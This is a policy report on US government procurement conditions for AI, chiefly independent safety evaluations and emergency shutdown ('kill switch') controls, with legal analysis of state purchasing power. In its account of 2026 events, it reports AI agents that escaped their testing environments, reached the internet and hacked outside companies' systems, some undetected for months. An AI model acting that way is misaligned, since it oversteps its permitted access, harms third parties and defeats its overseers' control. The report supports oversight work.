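# Government purchasing conditions that require independent AI safety evaluations and emergency shutdown controls

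## How governments buy AI, and what the two conditions mean

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers, and most AI reaches American cities and states this way. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that five of the seven could not develop their own AI. A purchasing condition is a requirement that a seller must meet to win a government contract, keep it or collect payment under it. Governments have long used such conditions for wider goals, such as favouring minority-owned businesses or sustainable products.

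Two conditions for AI systems became prominent in 2026. One is an independent safety evaluation, in which a body that neither built nor sells the system tests it for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The other is an emergency shutdown control, which the press calls a kill switch. It consists of the technical means and the procedure for a person to stop the system quickly. Officials have mostly had frontier models and agents in mind. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and agents are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text.

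In an invented example, a state benefits agency buys an AI agent that reads claims and writes to the agency's case system. The seller, which holds the contract, built the agent on a frontier model that another company, the developer, trained and serves over the internet. The agent handles 48,000 claims a month and takes 20 system actions on each, such as opening a record or filling in a field. That makes 960,000 actions over 160 operating hours, or 100 a minute. If staff need ten minutes to stop a faulty agent, it takes another 1,000 actions before it stops, enough to handle 50 claims.

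### Why the conditions came up in 2026

The immediate cause was a series of incidents at two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. AI agents under test broke out of their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked outside companies' systems without authorization, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Governor Gavin Newsom cited such behaviour in California's *Executive Order N-9-26* of 18 September 2026, describing agents that worked sometimes alone and sometimes together, and hacking that in some instances went undetected for months. In the order, he also asked for recommendations on independent verification and a kill switch. Five days later, Oregon's governor ordered work on purchasing standards that covers both subjects, according to Whole Community News' *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight*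 (2026).

The incidents happened during the developers' own testing, which makes a developer's assurance that its testing is sound less credible and strengthens the case for an outside check. They support a shutdown control less directly, because nobody can use one until they notice that an agent is misbehaving, which can take months. The escapes that CalMatters described also did not begin in a product that a public agency had bought and was using. Purchasing conditions could have affected them only indirectly, by changing how developers work in order to sell to governments.

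California's legislature had tried to require something close to both conditions by law two years earlier. Its *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the capability to shut it down promptly and write down the conditions under which it would do so. From January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had met the bill's requirements and had adequate internal controls. The audit was narrower than an independent evaluation because the developer remained responsible for testing the model for dangerous capabilities.

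Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it singled out large and expensive models, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also objected, in a passage of the veto message quoted by the privacy association IAPP, that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. A purchasing condition partly meets this second objection, because the benefits agency knows what its agent will do, to whose claims, and with what access, and can fit its demands to that use. However, the condition binds only companies that want the contract.

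In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A California Assembly committee noted that one version of the bill required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but did not require them to keep that ability.

### The steps of a purchase

A purchase starts with a need. In the example, the benefits agency has more claims than its staff can process. The agency publishes a solicitation, a document stating what it wants to buy and on what terms. Sellers submit bids, officials compare them, and the agency awards the contract to the winner. The agency then does acceptance testing, in which it checks the delivered system against the contract before accepting it and paying in full. It then puts the system into use, and later renews the contract, lets it expire or terminates it.

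Comparing bids can be quite mechanical. One procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues how ten city employees had each scored every bid for an IT purchase from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The ten then met to choose the three best bidders for a live demonstration. Safety is unlikely to decide the outcome of such a process if it isn't one of the scored criteria.

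An agency can attach a condition at several points in this sequence, and the choice affects how much the condition is worth:

- **Eligibility to bid.** The benefits agency could refuse to consider any bid that arrives without an evaluator's report. This is the strictest form, and it may leave the agency with few bidders or none.
- **Technical specification.** The solicitation describes a feature that the product must have, such as a control with which a supervisor can halt the agent. Acceptance testing then gives the agency a chance to try the control before it pays.
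- **Scoring of bids.** An independent evaluation earns points. A seller without one can still win on price, so the agency has expressed a preference and secured nothing.
- **Contract clause.** The duty binds the winner for as long as the contract runs. Developers update their models, and an evaluation of the version that won the bid is weak evidence about the version in use a year later. Only a clause can require a new one.

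Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to negotiate and sign contracts before they could use AI systems behind a seller's paywall, and that they often did not renegotiate afterwards. Several employees regretted the terms they had accepted once harms became apparent in use. An agency that plans to settle the details of a shutdown control after signing will probably have lost its bargaining power by then.

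Many purchases also skip the steps on which a condition depends. City employees can often buy cheap software with a government purchasing card, or start using a free tool, without any solicitation, and the city then accepts the seller's terms of use as they stand. A government can also adopt a contract that another government has already negotiated. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) warns that such cooperative purchasing can lock many jurisdictions into the same poor terms. A sound shutdown clause in the original contract would likewise pass to every government that joined it.

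Existing contracts could be improved considerably. In state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, the Federation of American Scientists classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate and found that 3.0% dealt with cybersecurity and 5.3% with transparency. In a separate set of more than 600 state AI contracts, it found a median value of about $1 million. A contract of that size gives an agency limited influence over a large developer and limits what the agency can sensibly spend on testing for a single purchase.

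### What makes an evaluation independent

Sellers can support a safety claim with evidence of very different strength. In self-certification, the seller signs a statement that it meets a requirement, and no outsider checks it. Under a California order of March 2026, for instance, companies that compete for state contracts will have to explain their own policies on AI safety and privacy, according to The Indian Express' *What to Know About California's Executive Order on AI*. Whether or not these explanations are signed, they come from companies with an interest in winning the contract.

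A developer's own tests are better evidence than self-certification because they involve measurement, but the developer still chooses what to test, under which conditions, and which results to publish. In an independent evaluation, the developer no longer makes those choices alone, and the evaluator has no product to sell. For the benefits agency, self-certification might be a letter promising that the agent stays within its task. The developer's tests might measure how often the underlying model fails to follow instructions. An evaluator could go further and try to get the finished agent to alter records it isn't authorized to change.

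The best evidence on what sellers volunteer comes from *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of the fact sheet of the GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments. The fact sheet has 23 open-ended questions for sellers about their AI product. Of 39 completed fact sheets, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. Other sellers reported an overall score from internal or proprietary data that nobody else could inspect. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. In interviews, several sellers described the form as a chance to show off their product.

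These findings have limits. The fact sheets are voluntary and many are public, and sellers worried about exposing sensitive information to competitors, so an empty field does not prove that no test took place. A signed certification with penalties for false statements might draw out more than a voluntary form. Kuehnert and colleagues see the fact sheets as a useful way to start a conversation, but say agencies should supplement them with other checks, including third-party evaluation. They also observed that agencies rely on established security certificates as a sign of quality, but that nothing comparable exists for a model's behaviour.

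An evaluation can involve outsiders without being independent. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026), Anthropic defended the safeguards of its model Fable 5 by citing thousands of hours of attempts to break them by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff. The statement mixes internal and external work and gives the developer's summary of both, so an agency that wants an independent evaluation needs the evaluator's own report.

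### Who can stop the system

"Kill switch" can refer to different powers held by different people. With an agency-side stop, the agency ends its own use of the system. For example, staff at the benefits agency could revoke the AI agent's login credentials for the case system, so that it could no longer write to that system even if the model kept producing text. A purchase contract can secure this stop more fully than any other because the agency can specify the control, try it during acceptance testing and use it without anyone else's cooperation.

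In a vendor-side stop, the seller or developer stops serving the model to one customer or to all. The contract can require the seller to cut off the agency's service on request. In the example, though, the developer runs the model, so the seller can promise only what its agreement with the developer allows. The agency therefore needs a flow-down clause, which requires a seller to pass a contract duty on to its suppliers. The agency could hardly expect one contract to get the model withdrawn from every other customer as well.

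If an agency runs a copy of a freely downloadable model on its own computers, the developer cannot shut it down, so the agency cannot ask for a vendor-side shutdown control. SB 1047 had the same limit. It defined "full shutdown" to cover the training of a model and the copies under the developer's control, but not copies held by others. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran models.

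In a government-ordered shutdown, a public authority orders a developer to stop a model, whether or not the government is a customer. Such an order rests on public law, and proposals to create a general power of this kind are a matter of regulation. A purchase contract cannot grant this power, but its use may well affect a purchasing agency.

On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic stated that to comply it had to disable both models for every customer, so a government restriction on who could use the models was carried out as a vendor-side stop. Running Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and Anthropic advised businesses that had built products on the model to switch to others, according to am.ee's *USA käsib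 Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report. The US Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic announced that access to Fable 5 would begin to return on 1 July, as the Russian site The Geek reported in *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*.

Twelve weekdays fell between the stop and that date. If the benefits agency's agent had depended on Fable 5, about 28,800 claims, at 2,400 a working day, would have gone to the fallback process, the manual or simpler process that keeps the service running while the AI system is stopped. The agency could have moved the agent to another model, as Anthropic suggested, but it would have been running a combination of agent and model that no evaluator had examined. A contract can address this in advance by requiring the seller to keep a substitute model ready and to have the agent evaluated on that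 model too.

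## What state and city purchasing rules now require

An agency that wants a contract to require an independent AI safety evaluation or an emergency shutdown control must currently write most of the wording itself. In 2026, the governors of Oregon and California both ordered work on purchasing conditions for AI, but neither order by itself requires sellers to provide either one. The orders direct state officials to propose requirements, which bind sellers only once they become part of a solicitation or contract.

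### Oregon's Executive Order 26-26

Oregon Governor Tina Kotek signed an order titled "Establishing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Procurement Standards for State Government" on 23 September 2026. According to her office's release, which Whole Community News reprinted, the state's chief information officer must develop standards or criteria for adequate third-party review of AI safety. The state must also assess whether a kill switch requirement for frontier models is viable. The chief information officer has 90 days from the signing to send the governor a proposal for carrying out the order.

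The order took effect immediately, but its only immediate effect was to give officials an assignment. A company that bid for an Oregon contract the next day had no new report to submit, because nobody had yet decided what an adequate review was.

Oregon is studying a shutdown requirement but has not imposed one, though press accounts differed on how far the governor's order went. KBND's *Oregon Governor Orders New AI Safety Standards For State Government* reported that it "calls for independent AI safety reviews", which a reader could take to mean that the reviews are already compulsory. The Stochastic Parrot's *One Order, Six Names, and a Kill Switch Nobody Ordered* (2026), an automated comparison of the coverage, found that the broadcasters KTVZ and KATU wrote of assessing a kill switch, while KOIN wrote that the order "allows" one. An outlet in Roseburg stated plainly, "The order does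 not require one now." The comparison is weak authority on its own, but on this point it agrees with the governor's release. Of the six accounts, only Roseburg's pointed out that the order governs the state's purchasing and places no requirements on AI companies as such.

Gov. Tina Kotek's order covers the executive branch and the frontier models that state government uses, according to *Gov. Tina Kotek orders new AI safety standards for Oregon state agencies* (Porter, 2026). Oregon's cities and counties therefore still buy under their own rules.

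If the benefits agency in the earlier example were in Oregon, it would need to know whether a state standard covered its AI agent. A standard that covered only direct purchases of frontier models would miss an agent built on another company's model, and agencies may well buy most of their AI in this form. If the standard used a threshold of training computation, such as the one in California's SB 1047, the agency would have to rely on the developer to say whether the model qualifies. Oregon could avoid both problems by covering any product that relies on a frontier model and publishing a list of those models.

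The term "third-party review" is also vague. A consultant who reads the developer's safety documents and finds them complete, without running the model, has done a third-party review in the ordinary sense. Oregon's criteria will be much more useful to a purchasing agency if they require testing and give the agency the evaluator's full report.

The criteria will also have to specify who may perform the evaluations. Oregon could approve evaluators itself or accept those recognized by another state. The second option may become practical because California adopted laws in September 2026 on independent verification organizations (SB 813) and AI auditors (AB 1405).

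Whether a kill switch is feasible depends on whether Oregon means an agency-side or a vendor-side stop. An agency-side stop is clearly viable, while a vendor-side stop is harder because it needs the developer's cooperation. The release mentions a requirement for frontier models, which suggests a vendor-side stop. It would be unfortunate if doubts about the vendor-side stop delayed the agency-side one.

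The 90 days end on 22 December 2026. Of the six outlets, only the Statesman Journal gave that date and named the official responsible, Terrence Woods, according to The Stochastic Parrot. No press report of a finished proposal had appeared by 4 December. Kotek must also reassess the need for the order every three months, so her first reassessment is due at almost the same time as the proposal. She has described the order as a safeguard until the Oregon Legislature and Congress pass comprehensive standards. It remains in effect until the governor ends it.

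A purchasing standard that rests on such an order could disappear quickly. A clause in a signed contract would normally survive, because the seller has agreed to it for the length of the contract. But long contracts work against the state when agencies sign them before the standards exist. The Federation of American Scientists found that some state AI contracts run for a decade or more. An Oregon agency that signs a long contract this autumn could therefore be unable to apply the new standards to it for years, unless the contract lets the agency add them later.

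### What already binds Oregon's agencies

Oregon's general rules on AI predate Kotek's order and are in force. The State of Oregon's Responsible AI Usage policy (2026) took effect on 16 June. Its aims include clear lines of human responsibility for all AI systems, openness within government and with the public about how the state uses AI, and systems for monitoring that use. According to the state's web page *Artificial Intelligence*, the policy covers both generative and agentic AI across the executive branch. The accompanying procedure does not cover the Secretary of State or the State Treasurer, and it replaced a February interim memo on generative AI, according to the State of Oregon.

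These duties fall on the agency, but they matter to sellers because an agency needs approval for uses that the state classes as higher-risk. The State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) sets out what an agency must add to its request. One trigger is "level 3" data, a category in the state's classification of sensitive information. An agency's use of AI on such data must comply with Oregon law, the state's security policies and consumer protection standards. Existing duties on confidentiality and data breach notification still apply, as do those for particular sectors such as health, finance and criminal justice.

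The benefits agency's claims would probably contain data of this kind. To get approval, the agency would have to explain how the AI agent handles the data, and the seller and the developer hold much of that information. The agency can ask for it in the solicitation, as a condition of bidding, and cite the approval process as the reason. This gives an Oregon buyer some leverage now, before December. However, the approval concerns whether this use of AI is lawful and well governed, and an agent could meet all the confidentiality rules and still take unauthorized actions.

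Oregon also bars state computers from running AI that certain companies develop or own, based on where those companies are registered, under a law that Kotek signed in June 2025, according to BillSponsor's *Oregon House Bill 3936* (2025). This ban is much easier to apply than a safety standard because an official can check a company's registration in minutes, while judging an AI agent's behaviour takes testing. However, the ban gives no information about the products that remain on sale.

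### California's Executive Order N-5-26

Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) on 30 March, before the summer's incidents came to light and almost six months before Kotek's order. California's order deals mainly with misuse and civil rights.

*California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley that Mondaq republished, lists the order's directives. Under the central one, the Government Operations Agency was to work with the state's technology and purchasing departments to prepare, within 120 days, new certifications for companies that want to do business with the state. Companies would have to "attest to and explain" their public safety policies and safeguards, including those on illegal content such as non-consensual sexual imagery, harmful bias in AI models, and violations of civil rights and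 liberties such as surveillance. The directive also covers companies that do not sell AI.

This is self-certification with an explanation attached. The explanation has some value because the agency can check a concrete account of a safeguard and hold the seller to it. In the benefits example, the seller might explain how it keeps the agent from rejecting valid claims from one group more often than from others, but nobody outside the company would have to measure the rejections. An independent evaluator could do so by giving the agent claims that differ only in the claimant's group and comparing the results.

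None of the directives on Wiley's list requires an independent evaluation or an emergency shutdown control. The departments may have been able to add an evaluation, since "public safety" is a broad phrase and the listed subjects are examples, but nothing in the list obliged them to. The examples concern how people use AI or how it affects their rights, rather than whether anyone can control an agent.

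Even the certification depended on a later decision by the governor. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) explains that the departments would submit recommendations in late July and that the governor would then decide whether and how to use them in state contracting. Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* (2026) nevertheless reported that the order "requires" companies seeking contracts to demonstrate how they reduce such risks. The California Governor's Office described the order more carefully in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), writing that it was to "explore" stronger standards.

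The 120 days ended on 28 July, and there is little public evidence of what followed. In the recitals of California's September order, N-9-26, Newsom lists the results of his first AI order, from 2023: guidelines for buying AI, required trainings, guidance on the effects of AI on vulnerable communities, and pilot projects. For N-5-26, he gives only the aim. This weakly suggests that the certifications were not yet in use seven weeks after the deadline, but recitals need not list every result, and the departments may well have delivered their recommendations on time. A company bidding in California can check whether a certification applies by reading the solicitation, because one that does not appear there is not yet a condition of that purchase.

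Newsom's later measures come closer to the two conditions, but they move away from purchasing rules. In November he released experts' recommendations for independent testing and a state power to order shutdowns, and he presented them as a blueprint for legislation, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Which companies California will buy from

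Under N-5-26, California's chief information security officer also reviews federal supply-chain designations, which the federal government uses to mark a company as a risk to its own purchasing. If the officer finds a designation improper, the state's technology and purchasing departments will issue guidance so that state agencies "can continue to easily procure from that company", according to the order as quoted by GovTech.

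The background was a dispute over Anthropic. Shortly before Newsom signed, a federal judge had blocked the Trump administration from putting the company on the federal blacklist, according to Broadband Breakfast. The new review decides only whether California keeps buying, and the federal designation still applies to everyone else, so Broadband Breakfast's description of the review as a state veto over the blacklist is too strong. State guidance also could not have restored Fable 5 during its suspension in June.

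The review is unusual as a safety measure because it keeps sellers in the market that a federal decision might otherwise have pushed out, which gives agencies more choice. The officer judges whether the federal government acted properly, not whether the company's models are safe, so a company could win the review without submitting any test results.

Under the other part, the Government Operations Agency was to recommend changes to the rules for suspending contractors and declaring them ineligible. The changes were meant to keep California from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties, including free speech, voting, and protection from unlawful discrimination and surveillance.

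Exclusion from all state contracts is a much heavier penalty than losing one, and a court's finding is better evidence than a seller's signed statement. But a lawsuit can take years, and a developer may replace its models several times before it ends. Requiring a court finding also misses some failures. If a fault caused the benefits agency's agent to alter thousands of records, claimants could be seriously harmed without any court finding that the seller had violated their civil liberties. An agency would need a contract clause on unauthorized actions to cover such a case.

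The remaining directives are mostly about the state's own use of AI. Officials were to give employees access to generative AI tools with privacy and security safeguards, expand training, test an AI website or app for public services, and advise agencies on watermarks for AI-generated images and video. They were also to publish a toolkit on data minimization, the practice of collecting and keeping no more data than a task needs. Because it was to include templates, special contract provisions and checklists, the toolkit is the part of the order closest to something a contract writer could use directly. Good data terms can also make a shutdown less urgent. If the benefits agency gives its agent access only to the claims in the day's queue, a faulty agent cannot reach the rest of the archive while staff work out how to stop it.

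### Templates that cities and states share

Cities rarely have the staff to draft such terms from scratch, so many use shared templates. The best known come from the GovAI Coalition, the network of state and local governments whose fact sheet Kuehnert and colleagues studied. The coalition also offers a template vendor agreement with contract terms on AI.

A buyer sends out the fact sheet before choosing a seller, to learn how the product works and how well it performs. The vendor agreement comes after the choice, when the parties settle their duties. A city that uses only the fact sheet gets information but no promise from the seller. It can partly fix this by attaching the completed sheet to the contract and having the seller warrant that the answers are true and will stay up to date.

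Neither template is law, so each has effect only when a government asks a seller to complete or sign it. A seller in a strong bargaining position can refuse or propose changes. A blank or evasive reply has no consequences for the seller unless the city requires bidders to answer fully or scores their answers.

Shared wording helps with subjects that ordinary state contracts neglect. In the contracts that the Federation of American Scientists examined, only 2.4% of the provisions dealt with fairness and accountability. A template lists such subjects for purchasing officers who might not have thought of them. It also means sellers don't have to answer a different questionnaire for every city, which gives them a reason to complete one properly.

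### Other states

Utah is instead giving its own technical staff the task of protecting the state's systems. Governor Spencer Cox signed an order on 6 October 2026 under which the state's Department of Government Operations will set up technical safeguards against cybersecurity threats and "rogue AI agents", according to KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government*. The article mentions no duty for sellers. State staff can protect these systems even if a developer refuses to cooperate, but their safeguards will probably still depend on what agencies buy, because staff cannot monitor or block an agent's actions if the product hides them.

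Utah's agencies must also consider adding human review to automated public services where a decision affects individual rights. This review limits the damage an agent can do before someone stops it. In the benefits example, ten minutes of faulty operation affects 50 claims, but if a person must approve every rejection, no wrongful rejection among them goes out before someone has reviewed it.

The protection is expensive. If the agent proposes to reject one in five of the 48,000 claims it handles each month, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each of those 9,600 rejections, the reviews take 800 hours a month, or the time of five full-time employees. An agency should include this cost when it compares bids, because a cheaper agent could cost more overall if it proposes a larger number of doubtful rejections.

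More states are acting on AI, but not all of their governors' orders set purchasing rules. In October, CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* reported that governors in Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia had issued orders or taken other steps on AI within a month. Maryland's order, issued the month before, set rules for data centers and has little to do with what the state buys. Governor Wes Moore also said that parts of the AI order he signed in 2024 were already "antiquated". A rule that names particular tests or techniques can go out of date just as quickly, and regular reassessments like Oregon's are one way to find outdated requirements.

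Moore and Governor Mike Braun of Indiana plan to develop an AI framework with other governors from both parties. If the framework covered purchasing, a common standard could make evaluations more affordable for states. For example, if an evaluation of the benefits agent cost $200,000, or 20% of a $1 million contract, few agencies would pay for it. Ten states with similar contracts that accepted the same report and split the cost would each pay $20,000, or 2% of the contract. They would have to use the same version of the agent and give it similar access to their systems, because an evaluation in one setting is weaker evidence about another.

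The table gives the position on 4 December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Independent evaluation | Who provides the evidence | Emergency shutdown control | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon Executive Order 26-26 | In force as an instruction to officials; proposal due 22 December 2026 | Not yet required; criteria in preparation | Undecided; a third party | Not required; under study | Executive branch, for frontier models |
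| Oregon Responsible AI Usage policy | In force since 16 June 2026 | Internal approval for higher-risk uses, which is not an independent evaluation | The agency | Human responsibility for all AI systems, which is not a shutdown duty | Executive-branch agencies, with exceptions |
| Oregon House Bill 3936 | Law; signed June 2025 | No; excludes products by owner | Company registration | No | State computers and networks |
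| California Executive Order N-5-26 | Recommendations due 28 July 2026; governor decides on adoption | No; self-certification | The seller | No | Companies seeking state contracts |
| Utah order of 6 October 2026 | Signed; agencies to carry it out | None reported | None reported | None reported; state builds its own safeguards | State agencies |
| GovAI Coalition templates | Voluntary | Only if the buyer makes it a condition | The seller, in the fact sheet | Only if the buyer makes it a condition | Governments that choose to use them, and their sellers |

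## What a state or city may demand as a buyer

A state has more freedom when it buys an AI system than when it regulates the company that made it, but it can lose that freedom by drafting a purchasing condition badly. Federal law sets two limits. The first is the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts have long inferred from Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states. It bars states from substantially burdening that trade without Congress's permission. The second is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. State purchasing statutes and international trade rules impose further limits.

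### The state as a trader

The market-participant doctrine exempts a state from the dormant Commerce Clause when the state acts as a buyer or seller. The U.S. Supreme Court had applied the doctrine in only three cases by 1984, when it summarized them in *South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke*.

In *Hughes v. Alexandria Scrap* (1976), Maryland paid a bounty for junked cars and demanded more paperwork from scrap processors in other states than from its own. The Supreme Court upheld the program because the state had entered the market itself and could favour its own citizens there. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), South Dakota sold cement from a state-owned plant only to state residents. The Court upheld this too, because a state acting as a trader may choose its customers.

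In the third case, *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983), Boston's mayor had issued an executive order requiring that city residents make up at least half the workforce on construction projects the city funded. The order extended beyond the contractors to their employees, but the Court upheld it because everyone affected was, in a substantial if informal sense, "working for the city".

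This reasoning helps an agency that has no contract with the developer. In the benefits example, the agency has a contract only with the seller, but the developer's model processes the agency's claims. The agency can argue that the developer is also working for it, at least for that service, so a flow-down clause can apply to the developer.

All three governments favoured their own residents or businesses, which is mainly what the dormant Commerce Clause forbids. An AI safety condition usually treats companies alike wherever they are based, so it might survive even without the exemption. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts generally uphold an even-handed state rule unless its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let stand a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs,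 although farms in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. A state would lose this advantage if it accepted evaluations only from in-state evaluators.

### Where the state's market ends

*South-Central Timber* sets the main limit on the market-participant doctrine. In 1980 Alaska offered about 49 million board-feet of state-owned timber for sale, on condition that the buyer partly process the logs in Alaska before shipping them out. South-Central, which had no mill in Alaska and sold almost all its logs to Japan, sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not authorized the requirement. Four justices added that the doctrine did not protect the requirement, because Alaska sold timber but took no part in the timber-processing market.

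Those four justices wrote that a state acting as a trader may burden commerce within the market in which it participates, but may not use a law or contract term to regulate other markets to any substantial degree. They distinguished Boston's order because it applied while the contractors were still working for the city, whereas Alaska's condition controlled what buyers did with logs they had already paid for. An AI service resembles Boston's projects in this respect, because the agency keeps using and paying for the system throughout the contract.

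In a footnote to the same opinion, the justices observed that if a government could attach any condition to a contract, Boston could have required every company that did business with the city to meet the residency quota on all its projects, including those with no connection to Boston. They rejected that result. A condition, including one on AI, therefore needs a connection to what the government is buying.

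Only four of the eight justices deciding the case joined this part of the opinion, so it is not a majority ruling. Two others would have sent the question back to the lower court, and two dissented. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, called the line between participating and regulating "artificial and unconvincing", because Alaska could have achieved the same result by selling only to companies with mills in the state. Lower courts have still relied on the four justices' test, and it would be unwise to draft a condition that fails it.

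### When a purchase counts as regulation

Preemption is a separate issue that depends on whether Congress meant to displace a state's purchasing choices as well as its regulations. The answer comes from four Supreme Court cases.

Wisconsin barred companies from selling to the state for three years if they had three court-enforced findings of federal labor-law violations within five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the rule because federal law already set the remedies for those violations, and Wisconsin was using its purchases to add its own punishment.

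In *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders and Contractors* (1993), known as *Boston Harbor*, the Supreme Court upheld a condition that a Massachusetts agency had set for contractors on its harbor cleanup. The contractors had to accept a labor agreement that the agency's construction manager had negotiated with the unions. The Court allowed this because the agency wanted to get its own project finished, and a private owner could have made the same demand.

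*Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008) concerned a California law that barred employers from using state grants and program funds to promote or deter union organizing. The Court held that federal labor law displaced these provisions because California was pursuing a labor policy rather than trying to buy goods and services efficiently.

Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Congress then passed its own sanctions, which the president could tighten or lift. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the federal law displaced the state's, even though Massachusetts was spending its own money. The Court reasoned that the state's fixed penalties undercut the president's flexibility.

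Lower courts have turned these cases into a more practical test. In *Cardinal Towing v. City of Bedford* (1999), a case about a Texas city's towing contract, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit asked whether a measure reflects the government's own interest in efficient purchasing, judged by how private buyers typically behave. It also asked whether the measure is narrow enough to rule out a general policy goal as its main purpose.

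*Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2007) may be a closer precedent for AI. In that case the Ninth Circuit, which includes California and Oregon, allowed rules that made state and local governments buy cleaner vehicles, although federal law stops most states and cities from setting emission standards for new vehicles. A government could thus require its own fleet to meet a technical standard that it could not have imposed on manufacturers generally.

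The purpose of a condition matters, so officials' statements about it can become evidence. A challenger would quote Governor Kotek's description of Oregon's order as a safeguard until lawmakers act, and argue that the state is using its purchasing to regulate. The benefits agency can protect itself by stating in the solicitation that the agent will update 48,000 claimants' records a month and that correcting its mistakes would cost the agency money.

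Contractors could also cite *Gould* against any rule that California adopts under Executive Order N-5-26 to exclude them over court findings on privacy or civil liberties. If a court had found that a contractor violated a federal statute with a complete set of remedies, the contractor could argue that California was adding a second punishment. The argument would be weaker for violations of California's own laws, or where the misconduct bears on the work that the state is buying.

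### Three draft conditions

No reported decision appears to have applied these cases to an AI safety condition, so the following assessments are analysis rather than settled law.

**An independent evaluation of the version that the state buys** is the safest of the three conditions. It concerns the product itself, and private buyers also commission tests of products they depend on. The agency can extend the condition to updates during the contract and to a substitute model that the seller keeps ready, since any of these may process the agency's claims. The developer may serve the same version to thousands of other customers, who would also benefit from the test. That should not matter much, because the agency needs the test regardless of who else uses the model.

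**Requiring an evaluation of every model the developer makes** is much riskier. It closely resembles the footnote's example of a residency quota on all of a contractor's projects. Most of the models would have no part in the state's work, and some might never go on sale. The doctrine lets a state influence "a discrete, identifiable class of economic activity" in which it is a major participant, and a $1 million contract hardly makes a state a major participant in the worldwide market for frontier models.

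A state has a serious argument for the broader demand. In the incidents of 2026, agents escaped during developers' own tests, and a buyer might reasonably doubt a supplier that cannot control its unreleased models. Private buyers also ask about a supplier's general security practices. The state could follow Rehnquist's suggestion and present the condition as a choice of trading partner, by stating that it buys only from developers that have all their models evaluated. That wording might help under the dormant Commerce Clause, but Wisconsin lost in *Gould* even though it was also choosing its trading partners.

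A narrower demand would keep most of the benefit. The agency could require evidence about the developer's security and testing practices only where a failure could affect the agency's service, for example where an agent being tested could break into the computers that run the claims model.

**A shutdown control that covers all the developer's customers** is the riskiest kind if state officials can use it. A benefits agency in Oregon could then interrupt service to an Ohio hospital that had never dealt with Oregon. This would plainly have a regulatory effect outside the state's own market, and it would force the developer to break its contracts with other customers.

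A weaker version would require only that the developer be able to stop the model everywhere, and would let the developer decide whether to do so. The agency can protect its own service with two narrower controls, one that lets the agency stop its own use of the model and one that lets the vendor stop the model on the agency's account. The agency could argue that it also needs the broader control in case a compromised model attacks its systems through another customer's account. But a court that asked what a private buyer would normally demand would probably be satisfied with the two narrower controls and sceptical of anything broader.

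### How federal measures treat state purchasing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order calls for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The proposal must not preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centers, or "State government procurement and use of AI".

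This exemption applies only to what the president's advisers may propose to Congress. The order also creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and tells the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with listed laws are to lose access to certain remaining federal broadband funds, and agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. None of these provisions exempts procurement, so a state purchasing law could in principle lead to a lawsuit or a loss of federal money.

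The practical risk is probably modest. The order does not itself displace any state law, so the task force would still have to persuade a court on some existing legal ground. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Attacking purchasing rules as such would also be awkward for the administration after it told its own advisers to leave them alone.

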